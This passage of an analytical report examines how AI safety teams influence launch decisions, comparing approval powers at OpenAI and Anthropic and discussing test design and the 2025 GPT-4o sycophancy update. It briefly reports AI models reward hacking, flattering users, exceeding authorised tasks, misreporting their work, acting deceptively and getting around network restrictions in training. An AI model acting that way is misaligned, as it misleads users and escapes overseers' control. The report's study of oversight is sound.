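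The decimals are less precise than they look. Fairfield and Charman admit that quantifying this kind of evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness, and they see the method partly as a way to find out where two researchers disagree. The result also depends on the priors. If the company's launches usually slip for engineering reasons and the researcher gives engineering a prior of 0.6 and the other explanations 0.2 each, engineering ends at 0.69 in the original calculation. Fairfield and Charman also suggest calling evidence decisive when it favours one explanation over another by about 1,000 to 1, whereas the memo favours the safety finding over engineering by 6 to 1.

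Many researchers use named tests instead of numbers. Bennett (2014) explains in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that an explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain viable, while a "straw in the wind" gives it only weak support. For example, the claim that a safety finding caused a delay fails a hoop test if the team made the finding after leadership had chosen the new date. Fairfield and Charman would drop the names because the strength of evidence can fall anywhere between these categories, but the available documents often allow only a hoop test.

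When a researcher uses an interview, the evidence is that a person made a claim, and the researcher should ask how likely the person would be to make it under each possible explanation of the decision. A head of safety who tells a reporter that her finding delayed a release might say so whether or not it did.

Dür argues that process tracing tends to understate influence because researchers rarely find every link in the causal chain and may take a missing document as proof that nothing happened. They also have no agreed standard for what counts as a lot of influence. He cites a study of an oil companies' forum that helped prevent a European compensation fund for oil spills. The study concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions, even though it got what it wanted. Dür recommends combining process tracing with preference attainment,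 which tends to overstate influence. That's sensible, though he concedes that it is unclear what to do when the two methods disagree.

### Which sources to trust

The table ranks the main sources on AI companies by how useful they are for distinguishing between rival explanations of a decision. The order is a matter of judgment and depends on the purpose. Lobbying records come last because they concern pressure on governments, but they would rank much higher in a study of how companies affect legislation.

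| Rank | Source | Who chooses to release it | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Court documents and testimony | A court or the other side in a lawsuit can force disclosure | Dated internal messages, answers under oath | Slow, and limited to the dispute |
| 2 | Leaks | A present or former employee | Documents that nobody wrote for the public | The leaker picks what to show |
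| 3 | Incident reports | Usually the company, sometimes under a legal duty or after outsiders find the incident | A timeline of who knew what | The company often picks the moment and the scope |
| 4 | Staff interviews | The employee, then the reporter or researcher who selects quotations | Reasons and informal pressure | Memory, loyalty and grudges |
| 5 | Parliamentary testimony | Lawmakers choose the questions, the witness chooses the answers | Public statements that others can check later | Rehearsed answers |
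| 6 | Framework version histories | The company | Exact wording and dates of changed rules | No account of who wanted the change |
| 7 | System cards | The company | Test results and safeguards at release | Little about options that leadership rejected |
| 8 | Lobbying records | Companies and lobbyists, where the law makes them register | Subjects and spending | Effort, which may have had no effect |

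The sources at the top are the scarcest. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may eventually make internal documents public, but a settlement could keep most of them private. Developers publish system cards with most big releases, so researchers rely on them heavily, but they cover only what the developer chose to test and report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies became less transparent about their large general-purpose models in 2025, after improving the year before.

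Independent tests can correct some of what a system card gets wrong. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the reward-hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap suggests that the two companies made different choices, but it does not show whether safety staff, product managers or a difference in the models' size and purpose led to those choices.

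### Scorecards and audits of promises

Several groups have checked whether companies keep their promises to governments. The most transparent of these audits covers eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. They gave a company a point for each yes supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

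The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. But a zero can mean that a company guards its weights badly, or that it guards them well and doesn't disclose how. Wang and colleagues left out leaks and press reports to treat companies equally, and they acknowledge that companies therefore control their own scores.

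At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Eight of them had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 published frameworks using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

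The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a broader assessment. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They relied mostly on public material and a company survey. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the results.

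According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Mistral came last with 0.33. In the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the top three had scored 2.67, 2.31 and 2.08. Their scores hardly changed, although the July edition criticised all three companies for retreating from their pledges to pause. That retreat is probably the index's most interesting finding for anyone studying influence, but the overall score barely reflects it.

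A company could get full marks for an excellent policy that hasn't changed a single decision. The policy may describe what the company was already doing, the company may never build a model that reaches the threshold, or it may rewrite the policy if a model does. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European rules, so those rules clearly affected the document. Showing that they also delayed a model or strengthened its safeguards would take a case in which the policy required something that leadership would otherwise have refused. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they did differently because of a commitment. This would help, though each company would be judging for itself what it would have done without the commitment.

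### What stays hidden

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A company that described exactly how it protects its model weights would help thieves, and it may have no right to publish what it shared with a government. But secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. A researcher who finds no warning in the public record can't tell whether someone wrote one that was never released.

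The people available to describe a decision are often those who stayed at the company. They have reasons to believe the company listens to them. Colleagues who left in anger have reasons to say it doesn't, and those who left quietly may say nothing. Records of projects are also incomplete. If safety staff talk an engineer out of a dangerous product while it is still a sketch, the product never reaches a launch review, so a study of launches will miss some of the team's best work. Dür describes the same flaw in studies that draw their cases from the European Commission's published proposals, which leave out any proposal that lobbyists blocked before publication.

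Announcements can mislead because companies and governments choose when to make them. Suppose a company has been preparing new monitoring for months and announces it the day after its chief executive meets a minister. The timing makes the minister look effective and the company look cooperative, so neither has much reason to mention that the work was nearly finished before they met. At another time, the company might prefer to say that it acted voluntarily. Purchase orders, job advertisements and early drafts are more reliable evidence of when the company made the decision than a press release.

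Anticipation is the hardest to observe, because it leaves less evidence the better it works. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) studies it using a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems, including leaders of groups that lobbied little or not at all, and compares how far they thought they had got what they wanted. If groups that don't lobby still get what they want, decision-makers may be anticipating their wishes or may share them.

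Inside a company, a researcher could look for a time when the reaction managers expected to their plans changed and little else did. If a safety committee lost its veto in March and managers began to submit launch plans with weaker safeguards in April, the veto had probably deterred them from doing so earlier. But companies tend to change such rules along with their leadership, budgets or strategy, any of which could also explain the weaker safeguards.

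## Who may approve, delay or block a model inside a company

A veto deters managers only if someone has the authority to use it. Companies describe their safety arrangements with words like "oversight" and "review", which can mean anything from an advisory role to the right to cancel a launch.

### Advice, sign-off, veto and the power to overrule

Advice is an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore. Sign-off is approval that a particular person must give before work can go ahead. A veto is a refusal that the decision-maker cannot set aside. The power to overrule is the power to reverse someone else's decision, whether it was an approval or a refusal.

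Suppose a safety team finds that a new model sometimes deletes files users told it to keep. Leadership thinks this is rare enough to accept and wants to launch on Monday.

| What the team has | If the team objects | If the team says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Leadership can launch anyway | The launch goes ahead |
| Sign-off | The launch waits, unless leadership gives the job of approving to someone else | The launch waits |
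| Veto | The launch is off, unless someone above leadership can lift the veto | The launch goes ahead |
| Power to overrule | The team can cancel the launch even after leadership has approved it | The launch goes ahead |

The last column matters because safety staff are busy and colleagues sometimes forget to tell them things, so a team with a veto can miss a dangerous model. Requiring the team to approve every launch makes it look at each one, but may hold up dozens of harmless products until leadership loses patience.

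Leadership can also hold back a model that the safety team considers safe. Whether the team can advise, sign off or veto, it can't force a release, so approval rules mainly restrain companies that want to go ahead.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendations on two reports, one on what a model can do and one on how well its safeguards work, as OpenAI explained when it updated its *Preparedness Framework*. Leadership can reject a recommendation, so the company's safety experts can only advise on whether to approve, delay or block a model.

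In 2024, OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee independent of management and gave it authority to delay launches until safety concerns were resolved, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, had already given the full board a veto. It also allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards it rated "medium" or lower, as MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported.

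In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage but does not require the Safety Advisory Group to be involved. OpenAI's judgments that the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. This could be loose drafting in a blog post, because the framework treats the group's recommendation as a normal step. But if leadership were in a hurry, the group could not use this wording to insist on being consulted.

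The standard that reviewers apply matters as much as their title. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't state how confident the company had to be that the safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A vague standard gives more power to whoever interprets it, which at OpenAI is leadership. The company is now rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI still described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines it published the same day covered reinforcement learning but not deployment.

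OpenAI has also changed whom its safety staff report to. Johannes Heidecke, who led the safety work, left in July 2026, and Saachi Jain took over, at first temporarily. The safety department now works under Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that merging safety with research would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development and launch decisions. It could easily do that, but it also makes the same executive responsible for research progress and for finding reasons to stop.

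In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this and told ETV Bharat that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The disagreement may partly be about whether specialists in several groups still count as one team.

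Staff have much stronger powers in an emergency, though those who can stop a run don't necessarily decide how long it stays stopped. The 30-minute rule for serious alerts is closer to a requirement than a permission, and it doesn't depend on leadership agreeing first. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家. Restarting takes longer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI assessed each paused workload before letting it resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

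### Anthropic

Anthropic gives one safety official a formal part in the decision itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the dangers of its models, the protections in place and the reasons for continuing. Anthropic promises to follow these steps:

1. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report.
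2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak arguments, and outside experts usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment.
4. They then send their decisions, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

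The officer's duties also include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, which looks like sign-off authority. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The officer has a veto if both must approve a decision, but only an advisory role if the chief executive has the final say. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them.

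The board and the trust normally hear of a decision after the two executives have made it. The exception is when Anthropic concludes that AI companies together are creating a high level of risk, but wants to go ahead because rivals already sell similar models and its own would add little to that risk. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis of the February version, describes a broader trigger, a decision based "partly" on such a comparison. The policy names nobody other than the two executives to judge how large a role the argument played. They could avoid needing this approval by justifying the decision by the model's own safety, though the board and the trust would still get the report and could object.

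Timing weakens the process too. Anthropic doesn't write a new Risk Report for each release, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model to the public. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it then has 30 days to publish such an analysis. Employees could therefore be using the model before outsiders can read why Anthropic thought this was acceptable.

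The trust's main power is to elect, over time, a majority of Anthropic's board, as Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They advised Anthropic as outside counsel, so they are well informed but not neutral. A board majority could presumably replace a chief executive who ignored safety warnings, but that would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch. In April 2026, Anthropic let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and required the trust's consent to the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Such a review can embarrass management, but it doesn't block a model.

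Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. They must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no vote, and get the board's approval. Control over changes matters because a company can escape an inconvenient rule by rewriting it, as several did with their pledges to pause.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three companies' frameworks include capability thresholds, and that xAI relied more than most on numerical benchmarks. A benchmark score is harder to dispute than a panel's overall impression. But someone still has to choose the benchmark and decide what to do when a profitable model narrowly fails it.

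Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI handled approval differently in the frameworks they published in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's February version, the response plan for a model that reached an alert threshold went to internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, for approval. At Meta, researchers and product staff reviewed the remaining risk, and a leadership team could then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In August, xAI wrote that it intended to name "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. None of these arrangements gave an independent safety officer the final decision.

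The table sorts the main steps by the strength of the wording. "Must" covers anything a company promised to do, whether or not a law requires it.

| Company | Step | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model passes a safety review before the next stage | Must |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the determination | May, in the November 2026 post |
| OpenAI | Leadership follows the group's recommendation | May |
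| OpenAI | The board committee delays a launch | May |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report | Must |
| Anthropic | Board and trust receive the decision | Must, after approval |
| Anthropic | Board and trust approve the report | Must, if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Anthropic | The trust asks for an outside review | May, and the company must then arrange one |
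| Google DeepMind (2025) | An internal body approves the response plan | Must, but the choice of body is flexible |
| Meta (2025) | A leadership team decides on release | Must |
| xAI (2025) | The company names risk owners | Intends to |

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

A prominent test of a board's power to overrule management came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no example. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day.

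The four directors who removed Altman had strong formal power because they sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's business, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, signed the letter too.

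Altman returned after five days, according to the headline of a MediaNama story from the time. Of the four directors who dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. The directors had the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive but could not make the dismissal last, because in practice the staff and Microsoft controlled whether the company would survive.

The evidence is mixed on whether the board fired Altman over safety, as people often say. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The company's summary, published in March 2024, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never published the full investigation. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts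 could be true, since the board could have lost trust in Altman over what he told it about safety without objecting to any particular product.

The case also doesn't show that a board would lose a fight over a single model. Employees willing to resign to save a popular chief executive may not resign over a month's delay to a launch. Later directors may have learned from the case to avoid confrontation, but establishing that would require evidence of a director who wanted to block something and held back because of what happened in 2023.

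### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between meeting that bar and avoiding "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models but too persistent. It was also reportedly more deceptive than its predecessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

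The cost in revenue isn't public. OpenAI held its developer conference the next day without the new model. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, already appears in Gray Swan's tracker, so the gap in the product line may have been short.

OpenAI didn't say who decided to hold back the model. Jain gave the explanation, but that isn't strong evidence that Jain's team made the decision, because a company that holds back a model for safety reasons would naturally have its head of safety explain why. Product managers might have wanted the same outcome, because customers dislike an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. Leadership also had reasons for caution. IT之家 reported that on 20 September another OpenAI model had got around the company's network restrictions during training, which led to an 11-day halt in training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The heads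 of the leading AI companies were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, if it made one, would help show which of these explanations is right. If the group advised against release while leadership was still preparing the launch, its influence was probably large. If leadership had already given up on the model and asked the group to confirm the decision, the group made little difference.

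ITPro noted that OpenAI would not say whether it planned to keep testing the model internally. Jain said safety mattered inside the company too, but the bar was "extremely high" for models it shipped to users. A decision not to sell a model may therefore leave open whether employees can use it.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays in one essay. Some reports ran them together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to a public release, but they belong to a training run. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* kept the two apart. The decisions had different reasons:

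| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment, with no particular incident behind it |
| General release of new frontier models | Until misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers, which detect harmful requests, fell short of the company's standard |
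| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help build more capable ones.

The delays took staff away from training. Anthropic had already moved dozens of people from training and related teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was now moving well over 100, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes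 that day, which forced some funds to buy, so some of the rise may have come from those purchases rather than from investors' views of the delay.

That detail comes from *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, which also points out that the decision was at least five weeks old when the press reported it as news. Anthropic had told prospective investors in a filing on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. Even so, the filing is decent evidence that the company did change its schedule, because a false statement in it would carry legal risk.

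When Amodei wrote about what "we" had decided, he could have meant himself, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or all of them. The policy doesn't help much in telling which, because it describes how Anthropic approves going ahead. In April the company clarified that it was free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, so Amodei may not have needed anyone's formal approval to wait. It is also unclear which models Anthropic held back and whether the trust learned of the delays before or after the decision.

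Of the three delays, the pause in releases is the most likely to reflect the influence of safety staff. It followed a specific finding that the classifiers weren't good enough, and such findings usually come from the people who test classifiers. The pretraining delay could have started with Amodei himself, who had been calling for a slower pace since September. But internal records might show that it started with security engineers, who had been asking for those six weeks since the spring.

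### Should the head of safety have a veto?

Critics have suggested that OpenAI give the chair of its Safety Advisory Group and the head of its preparedness work a veto over development and deployment. The argument is that people who know less about a model's dangers, and have revenue targets to meet, can currently overrule those who know most. Executives may discount a warning because a rival is about to launch, and the harm from a mistake would fall largely on people outside the company. With a veto, the experts wouldn't have to persuade executives who are under that pressure. Managers would also fix problems earlier if they knew that a launch could be blocked.

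The best argument against giving someone a veto over launches is that it changes who gets the job. Leadership may be willing to appoint a brilliant, stubborn critic if it can overrule her, but might prefer someone easier to work with if the appointee could stop any launch. So the fair comparison is between a weaker appointee with a veto and a stronger one without it.

Suppose ten dangerous launches come up over several years. Without a veto, leadership appoints Anna, who spots eight of them and persuades leadership to stop half of those, so the company avoids four. With a veto, it appoints Ben, who spots three and blocks all three. The company was safer when its head of safety could only advise. If Anna could persuade leadership only a quarter of the time, she would stop two launches, and Ben with a veto would be the better choice. In general, the veto helps if

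B > A × p

where B is the share of dangerous launches that the person with the veto would spot and block, A is the share that the adviser would spot, and p is the probability that leadership follows her advice. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well leadership listens. At a company where it nearly always does, a veto adds little and could lead to a worse appointment. Where it rarely does, even a mediocre official with a veto may be an improvement.

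Leadership can choose a compliant adviser too, which weakens the argument. A stubborn adviser can cause trouble even without a veto, because advisers influence what the board hears and what the company publishes. Leadership can also wait for an adviser's term to end. In 2025, OpenAI described the chair of its advisory group as a rotating post with a one-year term, so the next chair might support a launch that the current one opposes.

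Most of this problem goes away if someone other than the chief executive appoints the head of safety. A board committee could hire her, and only that committee could dismiss her. Many companies treat the head of internal audit in a similar way, because an auditor whose job depends on the finance director is of little use. A milder version would let the head of safety stop a launch for two weeks while the board considers it. She could then force a discussion without having the final say, and leadership would have less reason to fear her appointment. Either version still needs a board that is willing to disagree with the chief executive, and directors lost their seats after doing so at OpenAI in 2023.

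### A separate board for internal deployment

In their 2025 report on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues proposed two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, to supervise decisions about internal use. Both would also enforce the company's safety framework and its rules on which employees may use a model and for what. They would do this through technical monitoring and human review, and the company would write a system card before internal deployment begins.

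OpenAI's safety reviews and board committee already cover some internal use of models, but a body with no other job is more likely to notice when that use needs review. A committee responsible for everything from chatbots to corporate security will probably spend most of its time on public launches, which have dates, customers and press attention. Internal use often spreads gradually, from ten engineers to a thousand, and the committee may not notice when it should meet.

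The word "enforce" also implies more power than the advisory group's right to recommend. If enforcement includes cutting off employees' access against the wishes of research managers, the new board could veto internal deployment, and the argument about Anna and Ben would apply to its members. If the board can only report violations to the chief executive, it would be another adviser.

Anthropic's restriction on one of its models shows that a company can limit internal use without such a board. A board could add a duty to ask, before every expansion of access, whether the monitoring is good enough, even when the chief executive isn't worried. The board would also slow down safety researchers, who need early access to a model to find its problems. A sensible version would give them access before everyone else.

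## Influence through tests, thresholds and resources

The people who test a model usually know more about it than the executives who decide on its release. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, showed how such knowledge can give a subordinate control over a decision that belongs to the boss. They distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

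### When leadership follows the team

In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. At least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to pick blindly. At an AI company, the projects could be different sets of safeguards for a new model. Leadership has probability E of learning which set it prefers, and the safety team has probability e of learning which set the team prefers. If leadership knows, it chooses. If only the team knows, leadership accepts the team's proposal because its own guess would probably be worse. The team therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

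| What happens | E = 0.3, e = 0.8 | E = 0.7, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership knows and chooses for itself | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Only the team knows, and leadership follows it | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Nobody knows | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The team is equally good at its job in both columns, but it loses more than half its real authority when leadership becomes better informed. The calculation assumes that one side's chance of finding out doesn't depend on whether the other side has. In the last row, the boss in the model does nothing. An AI company with a launch date might instead release its AI system with whatever safeguards it already has.

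The team may also investigate less if it is often overruled, because it gains less from knowing the answer when leadership decides for itself. Suppose the effort needed to raise e a little further grows in proportion to e. Then if E rises from 0.3 to 0.7, e falls from 0.8 to about 0.34, and the team's real authority falls to 0.10, rather than the 0.24 it would have if e had stayed at 0.8.

Leadership also has to trust the team's aims enough to follow it. In the basic model this is easy, because the boss always expects to gain something from the subordinate's favourite project. A safety team can't count on that. Suppose leadership believes that a useful safeguard is worth $10 million to the company and an unnecessary one costs $5 million in delays. If α is the probability that the team's proposal is useful, leadership should follow it when

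10α > 5(1 − α), or α > 1/3.

If leadership thinks the team would object to any launch, α may drop below a third, in which case the team has no real authority, however good its tests are.

The team's trust in leadership also affects what it tells them. Let β be the share of its best outcome that the team can expect when leadership makes the choice. Aghion and Tirole show that the team gains from helping leadership investigate only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.8, a team with a β of 0.9 benefits from handing over its data, while a team with a β of 0.5 does better to present a recommendation and withhold the details.

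Bosses also investigate less when they are overloaded or rushed, so they approve more of what subordinates propose. At an AI company this helps whoever has a proposal ready. Three days before a launch, that is probably the product manager, unless the safety team has already prepared an alternative.

Aghion and Tirole suggest identifying who has real authority by finding out whom colleagues try to win over. If product managers visit the testing team before they set a launch date, they presumably think its opinion matters.

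### What to test and what counts as failure

Staff who design a test make several choices that affect its result, including how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model writes a working cyberattack in 10% of its attempts at each task, and the company treats a success rate of 50% as dangerous. If the test allows one attempt per task, the model scores 10% and passes. If it allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, the model scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and fails.

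Real attackers can try more than once, which is a good reason to allow ten attempts in a test. A product manager might reply that an attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked, and that failed attempts could alert the victim. Both arguments are reasonable, so whoever decides how many attempts to allow has a lot of influence over the launch. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low.

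Someone also has to summarise the results for executives. If a model refuses 99% of 900 harmful requests on familiar subjects and 60% of 100 requests about a new kind of fraud, its overall refusal rate is about 95%. An executive who sees only the overall rate will probably approve the model, while one who sees the two separate rates may ask about the fraud requests.

A company has to decide which tests can stop a launch. The others only supply information, which executives may find easy to disregard.

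### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI disregarded a warning of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong in an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also made other changes, including to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward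 signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

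OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable metrics, despite the testers' unease, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish between hard information, which the boss can verify, and soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. The testers had only soft information, while supporters of the launch had figures that anyone could check. But the A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and a model that flatters users may do well on that measure. Leadership could therefore feel well informed and still lack the information it needed. A test showing that the new version endorsed foolish plans twice as often as the old one would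 have given the testers a much better chance of stopping the launch.

The testers were experienced model designers, and OpenAI does not describe them as safety staff. It also does not say how many of them had doubts, who made the final decision, or whether anyone had asked for a sycophancy test and been turned down. Judging whether leadership should have listened would require knowing how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they doubted every second update, acting on their doubts each time would have held up half of the updates.

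OpenAI said its decision was wrong and changed its launch process. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence rested on judgment and the A/B tests looked good. The last promise gives testers more influence than a new test would, because it also covers problems that nobody has learned to measure.

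When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the reasons it gave also concerned the model's behaviour. That is consistent with this promise, though by then the company had other reasons to be cautious.

### Thresholds as decisions made in advance

A safety rule is easier to agree on before a model is ready for release. With a threshold, a company decides in advance how it will respond if a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. When a test later shows that a model has reached that level, the safety team doesn't have to argue for that response from scratch, and anyone who wants to launch without it has to justify breaking a published rule.

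Anthropic based its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on this principle. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for more dangerous models. In May 2025 the company activated the third level, ASL-3, partly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. In a post that also lists where the policy failed, Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers to block dangerous content. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own policy, but its account of the failures makes this claim more believable.

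Anthropic applied these safeguards without being sure they were necessary. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But even after supporting a long laboratory trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high. In an ordinary launch review, an executive might have demanded proof of danger before paying for classifiers, but the policy helped staff get the safeguards without that proof.

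Such a rule is weak because the company that wrote it can change it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed tests. That change was small and had a sensible reason, but Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much bigger change.

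Anthropic had pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this pledge with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards is not limited to these models.

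| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
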